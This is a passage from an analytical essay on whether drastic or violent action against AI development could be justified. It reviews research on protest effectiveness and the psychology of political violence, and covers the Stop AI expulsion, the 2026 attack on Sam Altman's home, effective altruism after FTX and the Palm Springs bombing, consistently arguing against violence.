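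Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in the summer of 2023, but by February 2025 it had returned roughly to where it started. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary change mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because Conservative voters changed their minds the most. Ministers also used the protests against their opponents, and one called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour won the 2024 election anyway and kept its policy of banning new licences. Nobody can tell whether its policy would have been different without the protests.

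The clearest downside was repression. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. Public opinion of such sentences depended on how researchers asked about them. In 2023 only 29% thought prison appropriate for non-violent but disruptive protest, but in 2024 a majority approved of the sentences for Just Stop Oil's activists. The group's unpopularity may therefore have made harsh punishment easier to defend, although support for tougher laws was widespread before the group existed.

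### From public opinion to the catastrophe

Even a campaign that wins may not reduce the harm it is aimed at. Berglund and colleagues studied opinion, news coverage and policy, but not emissions. A British ban on new licences will lower emissions only if other countries don't make up for the lost production.

It is even harder to tell whether a drastic tactic reduces the risk of human extinction. Researchers could measure whether an attack on an AI company changed public support for regulation, how many scientists left the industry, or how much its rivals spent. But some of these changes might well raise the risk while others lower it, and we would still need to know by how much.

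## What leads people to believe that drastic measures are justified?

Nobody has good evidence that a drastic tactic would make human extinction less likely, but some people are convinced that one would. Psychologists have studied why people approve of harming others for a good cause, while terrorism researchers have mostly studied the few who go on to do it. The factors that lead people to approve of such harm explain very little about who commits it.

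### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, to sympathisers, to people who think violence for the cause is justified, and finally to people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, to lawful activists, to lawbreakers, and finally to terrorists. A person can be high in one pyramid and low in the other. Some people join a violent group for friendship, status or excitement, and adopt its beliefs later.

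Very few people go from approving of violence to committing it. In 2007 the Pew Research Center found that 8% of Muslim Americans thought suicide attacks on civilians were often or sometimes justified to defend Islam. That would be roughly 100,000 adults, but in the two decades after 2001 American prosecutors charged only several hundred people with jihadist offences, many of them for sending money or trying to travel. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them.

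Approval of violence is also hard to measure. In a survey of 8,248 people reported in *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, up from 32.3% a year earlier, but the share who were highly willing to commit such violence themselves did not change. More specific questions tend to find less support. PsyPost's *New study uncovers psychological roots of partisan violence in the United States* describes three studies in which average support was between 7% and 11% for violence in general and between 4% and 10% for particular acts. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes a survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions and found far less support than ordinary polls had.

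In a 2025 Gallup survey of over 20,000 American adults, age was the strongest predictor of whether people said violence is sometimes acceptable for a political goal, and those aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to say so. In the studies of partisan violence, the most consistent predictors were dehumanising opponents and a "need for chaos", roughly a wish to see the existing order torn down. Someone with that wish has little in common with a person who reluctantly accepts a small harm to prevent a larger one, even if both give the same answer on a survey.

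### Caring about everyone and accepting harm

A person might approve of killing one innocent to save many because they care about everybody equally, or because harming people doesn't bother them much. Psychologists have used trolley cases for decades, but people's responses to them don't show which reason applies. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separates the two. They started with 94 statements, took advice from 11 moral philosophers, and tested 77 of the statements on 960 people. They kept nine, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

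Five of the nine statements measure *impartial beneficence*, a concern for the good of everyone, even at great cost to oneself. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody who needs it, and another is that failing to help a person is just as wrong as harming them. The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*. They include the claims that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds, and that a short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else would secure people's well-being.

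A strict utilitarian would agree with all nine statements, but the two attitudes are barely correlated among ordinary people. In a second sample of 282 people, 50 scored above the midpoint on both parts, while 118 scored below it on both. Kahane and colleagues found that people with more empathy, a stronger sense of belonging to humanity and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Acceptance of instrumental harm was associated with psychopathic traits, such as callousness, at levels well below a clinical diagnosis.

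These relationships are modest. The instrumental-harm score correlated at 0.32 with approval of killing in three trolley-style dilemmas, so it accounted for about 10% of the variation in approval. Impartial beneficence correlated at 0.21 with the same judgments. That result is uncertain because the team's earlier work had found that approval of such killings was either unrelated or negatively related to impartial concern. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, describes the scale's own results as showing no reliable association.

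The argument for drastic measures draws on both attitudes, combining concern for all of humanity, perhaps including people not yet born, with willingness to harm someone for humanity's sake. In the general population, the people most concerned about future generations are on average less willing to harm anyone for the greater good, although critics often suggest that the first attitude leads naturally to the second. But when Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to moral philosophers, the two scores were closely associated, probably because philosophers who accept the theory behind one part tend to accept the theory behind the other. So the link with callousness may not hold for someone who reached their view by reading ethics. In either group, a high score shows only that a person agrees with the scale's statements.

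### Moral conviction and sacred values

Most supporters of drastic measures probably don't work from a theory. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. If two people oppose nuclear power equally strongly, one because it costs too much and the other because they think it is immoral, only the second has a moral conviction about it.

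Such convictions can make people care less about how a result comes about. In a 2001 study, Skitka and Houston asked people to judge the death of a defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. When the defendant was clearly guilty, people judged the two deaths about equally fair. Procedure mattered more to them when his guilt was in doubt. If this carries over to politics, someone who feels sure that a company is endangering the world may see little value in waiting for a legislature to agree.

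Zaal and colleagues reported in 2011 that strong moral conviction about a protest's goal increased support for hostile protest among people concerned with preventing bad outcomes, but not among people concerned with achieving good ones. Campaigns against extinction aim to prevent a bad outcome, so their members might be more susceptible to this effect than most people, though nobody has tested this. Moral conviction also makes people more likely to vote and join peaceful campaigns, so it is a poor way to identify people who might turn violent.

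The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges study *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In 2007 they and their colleagues published experiments with more than 1,800 Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some deals also offered money or other material help. Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, these offers increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as an apology or giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced their opposition.

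Ginges and Atran then tested whether people who support violence care if it succeeds. In 2011 they reported one survey and five experiments from the United States, Nigeria and the Middle East. People's judgments about deadly violence between groups were strikingly insensitive to its chances of success. They treated it largely as a question of duty. People who think about violence this way would not be moved by evidence against the third premise of the five-premise argument, which says that the measure would work. They may use an expected-value calculation only to explain a decision they have already made. Dahlum and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who prefer non-violence.

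### Beliefs about the end of the world

Expecting a catastrophe might also make people more willing to accept extreme remedies. The best evidence comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, a 2026 study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. They surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

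The questionnaire measured how soon people expected the world to end, whether they thought humans would cause it, whether they thought God would, how much influence they felt they had over it, and whether they thought it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

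Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end of the world was near were more supportive of extreme action to prevent disasters, while those who thought God would end the world were less supportive. People who believed that humans would cause the end considered the risks more severe. Strangely, people who thought the end would be a good thing also supported extreme action. This effect remained after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiracy thinking, and they can't explain it.

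Together, beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people considered the risks, and about 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. Those figures are substantial for a survey, but they don't measure support for extreme action. The study also can't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, since something else might cause both. None of the three extreme actions is a private attack, so someone who supports one, such as having the state spend a tenth of the economy on preventing a pandemic, may be law-abiding.

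Some people who tell researchers that the world will end soon may not really believe it. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one person in seven said the end of the world was near and 8% said it would come that December. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. Others may sincerely believe it and find the belief calming. Billet told DW that people can cope better with global threats if they think they have a role to play in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards.

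### Significance, friends and grievances

Many people hold beliefs like these but few act on them, so something else must explain why those few do. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski attributes it to the quest for significance, the desire to matter and to deserve respect. In his theory, a person becomes violent when three things come together: a strong need for significance, often after a failure or humiliation; a narrative in which violence for a cause earns significance; and a network of people who accept that narrative and admire those who live by it.

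Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested the theory in 2017 on 1,496 people who had committed politically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had suffered failures at work or in their personal relationships, or if they had radical friends. Comparing violent and non-violent offenders is useful because a study of violent people alone can't show what distinguishes them. But the researchers relied largely on public records, which probably describe a violent offender's troubles in more detail than a non-violent offender's.

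Preventing extinction offers more significance than almost any other cause, because whoever achieved it would have saved everyone. Someone who concludes that the fate of humanity depends on what they do next week has reason to check whether they like that conclusion too much. A weakness of the theory is that nearly everybody wants to matter. Scientists, soldiers and peaceful campaigners satisfy the same need in other ways, so the need can't predict violence without the narrative and the network.

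Friends seem to matter a great deal. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied 172 jihadists in 2004 and found that about two-thirds had joined through existing friendships. Even people who attack alone are seldom completely isolated. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in 2014 and found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism.

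Grievances also contribute, especially when people feel that nobody in power is listening. PsyPost describes a survey in which anger was associated with more support for political violence among people who thought the government did not respond to people like them. People who believe that lawful methods are hopeless accept the fourth premise, that nothing milder would work. The survey suggests that they may come to accept it through disappointment as much as by comparing the alternatives.

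McCauley and Moskalenko proposed in 2014 that lone attackers tend to fit one of two profiles. Some are isolated people with a grievance, experience with weapons and often a psychological disorder. Others, whom they call "caring-compelled", feel strangers' suffering very strongly and believe they have a personal duty to stop or avenge it. The second profile is rarer but closer to what we would expect of someone who acts on the argument for drastic measures. It also complicates the results from the Oxford scale by suggesting that strong empathy, which usually makes people less willing to do harm, can in unusual cases contribute to violence.

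### Mental illness

Early research on terrorist groups found that most of their members were psychologically normal. But about 32% of the 119 lone attackers in Gill and colleagues' sample had a history of mental illness or personality disorder. In 2015 Emily Corner and Gill calculated that the odds of mental illness were more than 13 times as high for lone attackers as for members of terrorist groups. One likely reason is that groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable.

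But 32% is not clearly higher than the rate in the general population. Surveys find that nearly half of Americans meet the criteria for a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The difference is clearer for particular conditions. A later study of 153 lone attackers by Corner, Gill and Oliver Mason found schizophrenia in about 8.5% of them, compared with around 1% of the public. Still, most of the attackers had no such diagnosis, and almost nobody with schizophrenia ever commits a terrorist act.

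We also can't tell from a diagnosis whether the illness caused the attack. A person can be ill and still carefully plan an attack for political reasons. And we can't infer illness from the belief that AI threatens humanity, since many leading researchers share it.

### Violence motivated by fears about AI

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026, on the homes of Sam Altman and a councillor who had supported a data centre, led terrorism researchers to ask whether AI was becoming a cause of violence in its own right. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* discusses an analysis published that month in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, credits the analysis's framework to Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal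 Military College of Canada.

Veilleux-Lepage groups grievances about AI into three domains: the economy, where people may lose their jobs; the power of the state and other institutions; and personal and social life. All three involve an "accountability gap". If a computer system wrongly rejects a claim for benefits, for example, there may be no single person who made the decision. The claimant may then direct their anger at someone visible, such as a chief executive or a local politician. AI's rapid adoption makes this worse, because courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to adapt.

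Fear of extinction falls under the second domain but differs from the other grievances because the harm hasn't happened yet. Whether it leads to violence therefore depends on how credible people find the threat and whether they think any lawful way to stop it remains. These two conditions closely match the second and fourth premises of the argument for drastic measures. The framework has no equivalent of the third premise because it is meant to explain why people attack, not whether their attacks achieve anything. Veilleux-Lepage doesn't claim that grievances are enough to cause violence, and the framework is a theory that still needs testing.

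In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) divides anti-technology grievances into threats to people's material security, their sense of what it is to be human, and their survival. Lubrano thinks anti-technology violence has been rising quietly for fifteen years. That may be right, but it is hard to check because, as Lubrano acknowledges, nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of the attacks and researchers have often classified them under other causes.

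*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more cautious about the trend. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), McCabe counts both April attacks as terrorism but finds no organisation behind them, no link between them and no sign of a wider campaign. McCabe thinks the danger would grow if attackers began to copy one another, if extremist communities openly endorsed violence, or if more people decided that protests and elections could not stop the technology. McCabe gives the example of the African National Congress, some of whose members turned to sabotage in 1961 after the South African police had fired on protesters and the government had banned the organisation.

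The Cold War movement against nuclear weapons, which the CSIS report also mentions, is a better comparison. Its members had good reason to fear the destruction of civilisation, and they failed for decades to achieve disarmament. They damaged some property but remained mostly peaceful. Fear of extinction and years of political disappointment are therefore not enough to make a movement violent, at least where people can still organise and vote.

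There seems to be no survey of whether people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are more likely to support violence. The nearest result is in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), which quotes research that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Fear of technology is much broader than fear of extinction, since it can include worries about jobs or surveillance. A robust association also need not be large. If 5% of people who don't fear technology supported violence, and 8% of people who do, a big enough survey would reliably detect the difference, even though 92% of those who fear technology would still reject violence.

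Fear of AI is also far too common to identify attackers. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that in the 2026 Chapman University survey, 51.9% of Americans were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7% were afraid of it harming the economy. That would be well over 100 million adults. Even if a hundred of them became violent, they would be fewer than one in a million of the people who fear AI.

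Some researchers blame the way people talk about AI. Abrams argues that apocalyptic warnings, including those from AI executives, make people more tolerant of risk and so more willing to support extreme action. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that Veilleux-Lepage, speaking at an event in July, instead blamed executives' insistence that AI will inevitably change everything. Veilleux-Lepage's explanation fits the research on grievance better, because it concerns people's sense that they have no say. Abrams's explanation relies on the kind of correlation that Billet and colleagues found, which may not be causal. If the warnings are accurate, toning them down would also leave the public less prepared for the danger.

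### What psychology cannot settle

Most of this research examines what people who have committed or endorsed violence have in common. Much less of it covers people who work through the five premises, find them plausible and then do nothing. Such people don't appear in criminal records, and surveys seldom ask for anyone's reasoning. The moral philosophers who took the Oxford scale are one of the few such groups that psychologists have examined, and their answers didn't follow the usual pattern.

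Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, and chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments. Psychological explanations are also easy to abuse. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included an obsession with reforming society. If someone sets out the premises of an argument, we can examine those premises without knowing about the person's childhood or friends. But if a would-be attacker asks us to trust their feeling that an attack would work, their motives are relevant, because the feeling is the only evidence they have offered.

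People who oppose drastic measures have biases too. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, simply because they are that way. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested detecting it by imagining the situation reversed. Someone who thinks a worldwide ban on superhuman AI would be far too drastic could ask whether they would want to repeal the ban if it already existed. If they wouldn't, their objection may be mostly to change. Opponents may also have an interest in the outcome, especially if they work for an AI company or own shares in one.

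*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm we cause more severely than equal or greater harm we allow. In a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. Many would not vaccinate a child even if the vaccine was considerably less likely to kill than the flu was. This looks like a plain mistake, since the same child faces both risks and would be safer with the vaccine.

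A similar bias might explain some resistance to lawful but drastic policies, such as an emergency shutdown of data centres that would cause some deaths and probably prevent more. It explains less convincingly why people refuse to approve of killing. The vaccine would protect the same child it puts at risk, while an assassin kills one person to benefit others. A deontologist thinks that difference is morally important, and an experiment on vaccines can't show that this view is a bias.

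## How have movements responded to members who turn to drastic measures?

When someone in a movement starts talking about violence, the other members have to decide whether to expel that person, whom to warn and what to say in public. Groups that oppose AI development faced these decisions in November 2025, and five months later they had to answer for an attack by an outsider.

### The alarm over a former Stop AI leader

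PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. It counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to break any law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved with the group, wanted to block AI companies' doors. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out", according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which accepted arrest as a tactic but prohibited violence.

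In mid-November 2025 Kirchner fell out with other members of Stop AI over the wording of material for a demonstration. The group said he then assaulted a member who had refused him access to its funds, and renounced non-violence. It told the police about its concerns and expelled him. On 21 November he missed a court hearing about an earlier blockade, and members found his home unlocked and empty. They warned the police again and alerted the main AI companies. An AI safety researcher also phoned some companies' security teams. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors.

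Accounts differ about how definite the threat was. People who called the police that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a member of OpenAI's security team who saw no sign of "active threat activity". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the alleged victim stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. In its published statement, Stop AI said only that the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tried him on these allegations.

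City Journal argues that Stop AI's beliefs gave Kirchner a moral reason for violence, but it credits the group with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police. The group's members acted within days, even though he was one of their founders and doing so somewhat damaged their reputation. We can't tell whether they prevented an attack, because we don't know whether he would have carried one out.

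In part of its statement, the group told Kirchner that members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his work on AI had to be over, whatever happened next. But someone who is considering violence may be more likely to stop if they think they can still return to ordinary life. The group could have offered him that without offering him his old role. The commenter also disliked the statement's last words, a promise to win, which seemed badly judged when hundreds of OpenAI's employees had reason to be frightened.

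PauseAI US responded by emphasising its distance from Stop AI. Its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and avoid violence. It turns away protest signs that show blood, and assigns somebody to keep the pavement clear. These rules probably protect the organisation, but the people who found them too restrictive started a smaller group, where nobody from PauseAI could supervise them. Expelling a member can therefore protect a movement's reputation without making anybody safer, unless someone stays in touch with that member or, as Stop AI did, warns the people at risk.

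### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, on 10 April 2026 after the attack on Altman's home and threats at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured. California prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. These charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and destroying property, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years respectively. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

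Authorities say he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. According to an earlier Associated Press report, he allegedly wrote in it that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing. If the document is genuine, he seems to have accepted the critics' view that people who fear extinction are insincere unless they act violently.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, gives a different explanation in WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026), describing him as autistic and in a mental health crisis. She calls the case a "property crime, at best" and accuses prosecutors of exaggerating it to please a billionaire. She has also said that he publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that she would have brought the same case whoever the victim was. Courthouse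 News reports that a prosecutor said at a detention hearing that the defendant had planned the attack for weeks. Both accounts could be true, but they could lead to very different verdicts on what he intended.

In July the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. His diagnosis made him eligible to ask for treatment instead of prosecution, according to ABC7 San Francisco (2026), but his lawyers were not asking for it at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

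All three organisations that reporters asked about or quoted condemned the attack, and two had had some contact with the accused. He had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. In a message from December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Elmore said that this international server was separate from the channels her American group uses to organise, and that he never had a role in it.

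Stop AI said that, several months before the attack, he joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest funder, and its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development inspired PauseAI's name. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. Reports of the case do not mention any contact between the institute and the accused.

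These links are weak, because anyone could join either forum and both groups had rules against violence before he arrived. The number of messages he wrote doesn't show whether the groups influenced him or whether he was already preoccupied with extinction and sought out people who shared his fear.

### Condemning violence as wrong or as useless

When Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed him, publicly urged him not to do anything violent because it "would fail miserably" and have terrible consequences for the movement. Sherman's reason was practical, unlike the moral one in Aguirre's statement.

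Organisers who talk mainly about damage to their movement seem to care more about its reputation than about the person someone tried to kill. But a purely moral statement won't persuade someone who already believes that the danger overrides the usual prohibition, and who needs to hear why an attack wouldn't reduce that danger. Zvi Mowshowitz gives both moral and practical reasons, which seems the best policy, and quotes Nate Soares's remark that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

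The research on sacred values gives some support to including the moral reason, since it suggests many people judge violence by duty rather than results. Nobody has tested which kind of statement works better on someone considering an attack.

People also disagree about whether movements should discuss the arguments for violence at all. Those who favour a taboo point out that planning violence with others is a crime, and that arguing openly for attacking opponents gives them a reason to do the same. Discussion would also provide damaging quotations. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that once people associate a movement with violence, its enemies could stage an attack and blame the movement, which would struggle to prove its innocence. A forum full of debates about violence would make it easier to frame the movement in this way.

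But silence leaves a person alone with an argument they may find convincing. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but by the group's own account it also ended the conversation with Moreno-Gama. Nobody there learned why he had asked. Blaming the volunteers would be unfair, because they had only a stranger's one-line question to go on, and he might have left whatever they said. A moderator could still forbid the subject in public and ask the person about it privately. A movement can also publish essays that explain why violence is wrong and would fail, while banning debates about whom to attack.

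False beliefs about the other side may increase support for violence. In 2022 Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported that American Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported political violence. When researchers told them the true figures, their own support for violence fell, and the effect was still detectable about a month later. If the same is true in disputes over AI, people who insist that everyone who fears extinction must secretly favour violence may be making violence more acceptable to their own side. Mowshowitz reports that an investor had called for violence against Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, so the danger exists on both sides.

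### Do warnings of extinction share the blame?

In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that constant talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people even if no one calls for violence. Much of the evidence comes from Stop AI's founders. One of them, Reichstadter, wrote in September 2024 that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AI developers would be shot. That statement is hard to reconcile with Stop AI's claim that it has always adhered to non-violence, although he was writing about what others might do, and the group says it removed him in 2025.

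Kirchner said on Sherman's podcast in October 2024 that a criminal record didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead. Such a forecast can weaken the deterrent effect of prison, which depends on people expecting to have a future. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction still expects a 90% chance of living with the consequences of a crime, while someone certain of extinction within a few years has much less to lose. Overstating the danger may therefore weaken restraint more than mentioning it does.

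After the attack on Altman's home, one commentator went further than Weiss-Blatt, saying that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such acts and had to stop. Mowshowitz objects that she offered no argument about whether the idea was true. He also objects to a White House official's attempt to equate predictions of extinction with incitement. If AI does threaten everyone, keeping quiet for fear of inspiring violence would leave voters and politicians unable to do anything about the threat.

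Mowshowitz does, however, want people to stop making some statements even if they consider them accurate. He asks them not to call AI developers murderers or evil, and not to say that the companies brought an attack on themselves or that violence is inevitable if nobody stops the companies. But he thinks people who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone should keep saying so and giving their probabilities.

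This is a sensible place to draw the line. A forecast supports the claim that a catastrophe is likely, but calling someone a murderer also says they are guilty, which encourages listeners to think of an attack as defence against an aggressor. Stop AI does this when it describes OpenAI's work as the "attempted murder" of every living thing, and Krueger's comparison with a gun to everyone's head comes close.

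Evidence on violent language is limited. Nathan Kalmoe found in 2014 that political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. That is a reason to avoid such metaphors, but Kalmoe didn't test whether forecasts of disaster have the same effect.

Softer language has drawbacks too. The word "reckless" may sound evasive to a campaigner who sincerely believes that executives are knowingly risking billions of lives. Some supporters of AI also call anyone who delays it a murderer, arguing that AI will cure diseases. A rule requiring softer language would be hard to defend if only one side followed it, though each side can follow it without waiting for the other.

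Activists couldn't end the warnings by themselves. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) points out that AI companies have spent years describing their own products as dangerous, partly because fear is good marketing. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to moderate their rhetoric and tactics. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. Weiss-Blatt may still be right that these groups' language affects a few unstable people, but two cases can't show how often that happens, particularly when one of the men had not been tried and nobody had found the other.

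### Effective altruism after FTX

The effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, faced a similar problem with fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was among its best-known supporters and largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after it emerged that billions of dollars of customers' money were missing. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

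Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty herself, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that theory. She also said he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. That bet has a positive expected value. If the present world is worth 1 and heads would make it worth 2.1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.05.

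The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, responded within days. He said that anyone involved in fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and quoted warnings that he and others had already published. In his 2022 book, he had written that naive calculations in favour of doing harm for good ends are almost never correct in practice. In 2020 Toby Ord had told readers worried about existential risk never to act without integrity, however much was at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who ran one of the movement's largest funders, had written two months before the collapse that trying to maximise a single good is dangerous, and that most effective altruists avoid the danger by being moderate.

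These quotations show that the movement objected to fraud before the event. They also show that publishing an objection isn't enough, because the movement's most powerful donor seems to have ignored the warnings. A person who thinks rules are for people who can't calculate consequences will assume that such warnings don't apply to them.

*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. A law firm later investigated for Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of the movement's projects, and found no evidence that its staff or trustees had known about the criminal fraud. Both accounts may be correct, since people can hear that a donor is dishonest without knowing that he is stealing. The leaders had much more time to act on warnings than Stop AI did, and much more to lose, because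 Bankman-Fried was giving their projects a great deal of money.

It is unclear how much his ethics had to do with the crime. Soon after the collapse he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, and MacAskill later doubted that the fraud resulted from a careful calculation about doing good. If his ethics had little to do with the fraud, better philosophy wouldn't have prevented it, but ordinary financial controls might have. Surveys after the collapse found that effective altruists had become less satisfied with their community and less trusting of its leaders. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone became less willing to break rules for the greater good.

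### Antinatalists after the Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a bombing outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injured four people and killed Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, whom the FBI identified as the bomber. The FBI called it terrorism. In recordings and writings that investigators attributed to him, Bartkus objected to people being brought into existence without their consent. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials for the attack. Park died in custody that June, before trial.

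Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children, usually because life contains so much suffering. Antinatalist organisations and forum moderators condemned the bombing and stressed how far their view is from Bartkus's. They had a good philosophical case. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist philosopher, had argued since 2006 that coming into existence is always a harm, but also that death is usually a harm to someone who already exists, so his position doesn't imply that anybody should kill. An antinatalist who objects to imposing life on people without their consent also has an obvious reason to object to imposing injury or death on them.

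Two more extreme views are harder to separate from the attack. Pro-mortalists think that death is generally better than continued life. Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelt backwards, think that all sentient life should end, and often discuss whether they would press an imaginary button that ended it painlessly, as Smart's benevolent world-exploder would. An efilist can say that a bombing causes terror and pain without bringing the end of suffering any closer. That is true, but it makes the condemnation depend on the bombing's results. Many efilists add that violence is wrong in itself, but they then have to explain why pressing the button would be different.

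People who fear extinction from AI are in an easier position, because they aim to keep people alive and an attack harms the kind of being they want to protect. They still face the difficulty that effective altruists had with Bankman-Fried, because critics can describe the attacker as someone who accepted the movement's premises and took them seriously. In all three movements, leaders answered by pointing to a principle that the person had rejected or ignored. That is a fair defence against blame, but it does little to dissuade the next person who rejects the principle.

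### Platform bans

Discord banned Moreno-Gama three days after the attack, citing his behaviour outside the platform. He was already in jail, so the ban can't have prevented anything. Reddit went further after the Palm Springs bombing and closed its main efilist forum, but left the larger antinatalist one open.

Researchers have evaluated bans of this kind, though not for their effect on violence. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, many of their users left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2021 that when two banned or restricted communities moved to their own websites, they became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one, which supported Donald Trump, the remaining users' language became more hostile. A ban may therefore reduce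 the number of people who encounter an idea while making its most committed supporters more extreme. Because attackers are so few, a platform could shrink an idea's audience and still increase the danger.

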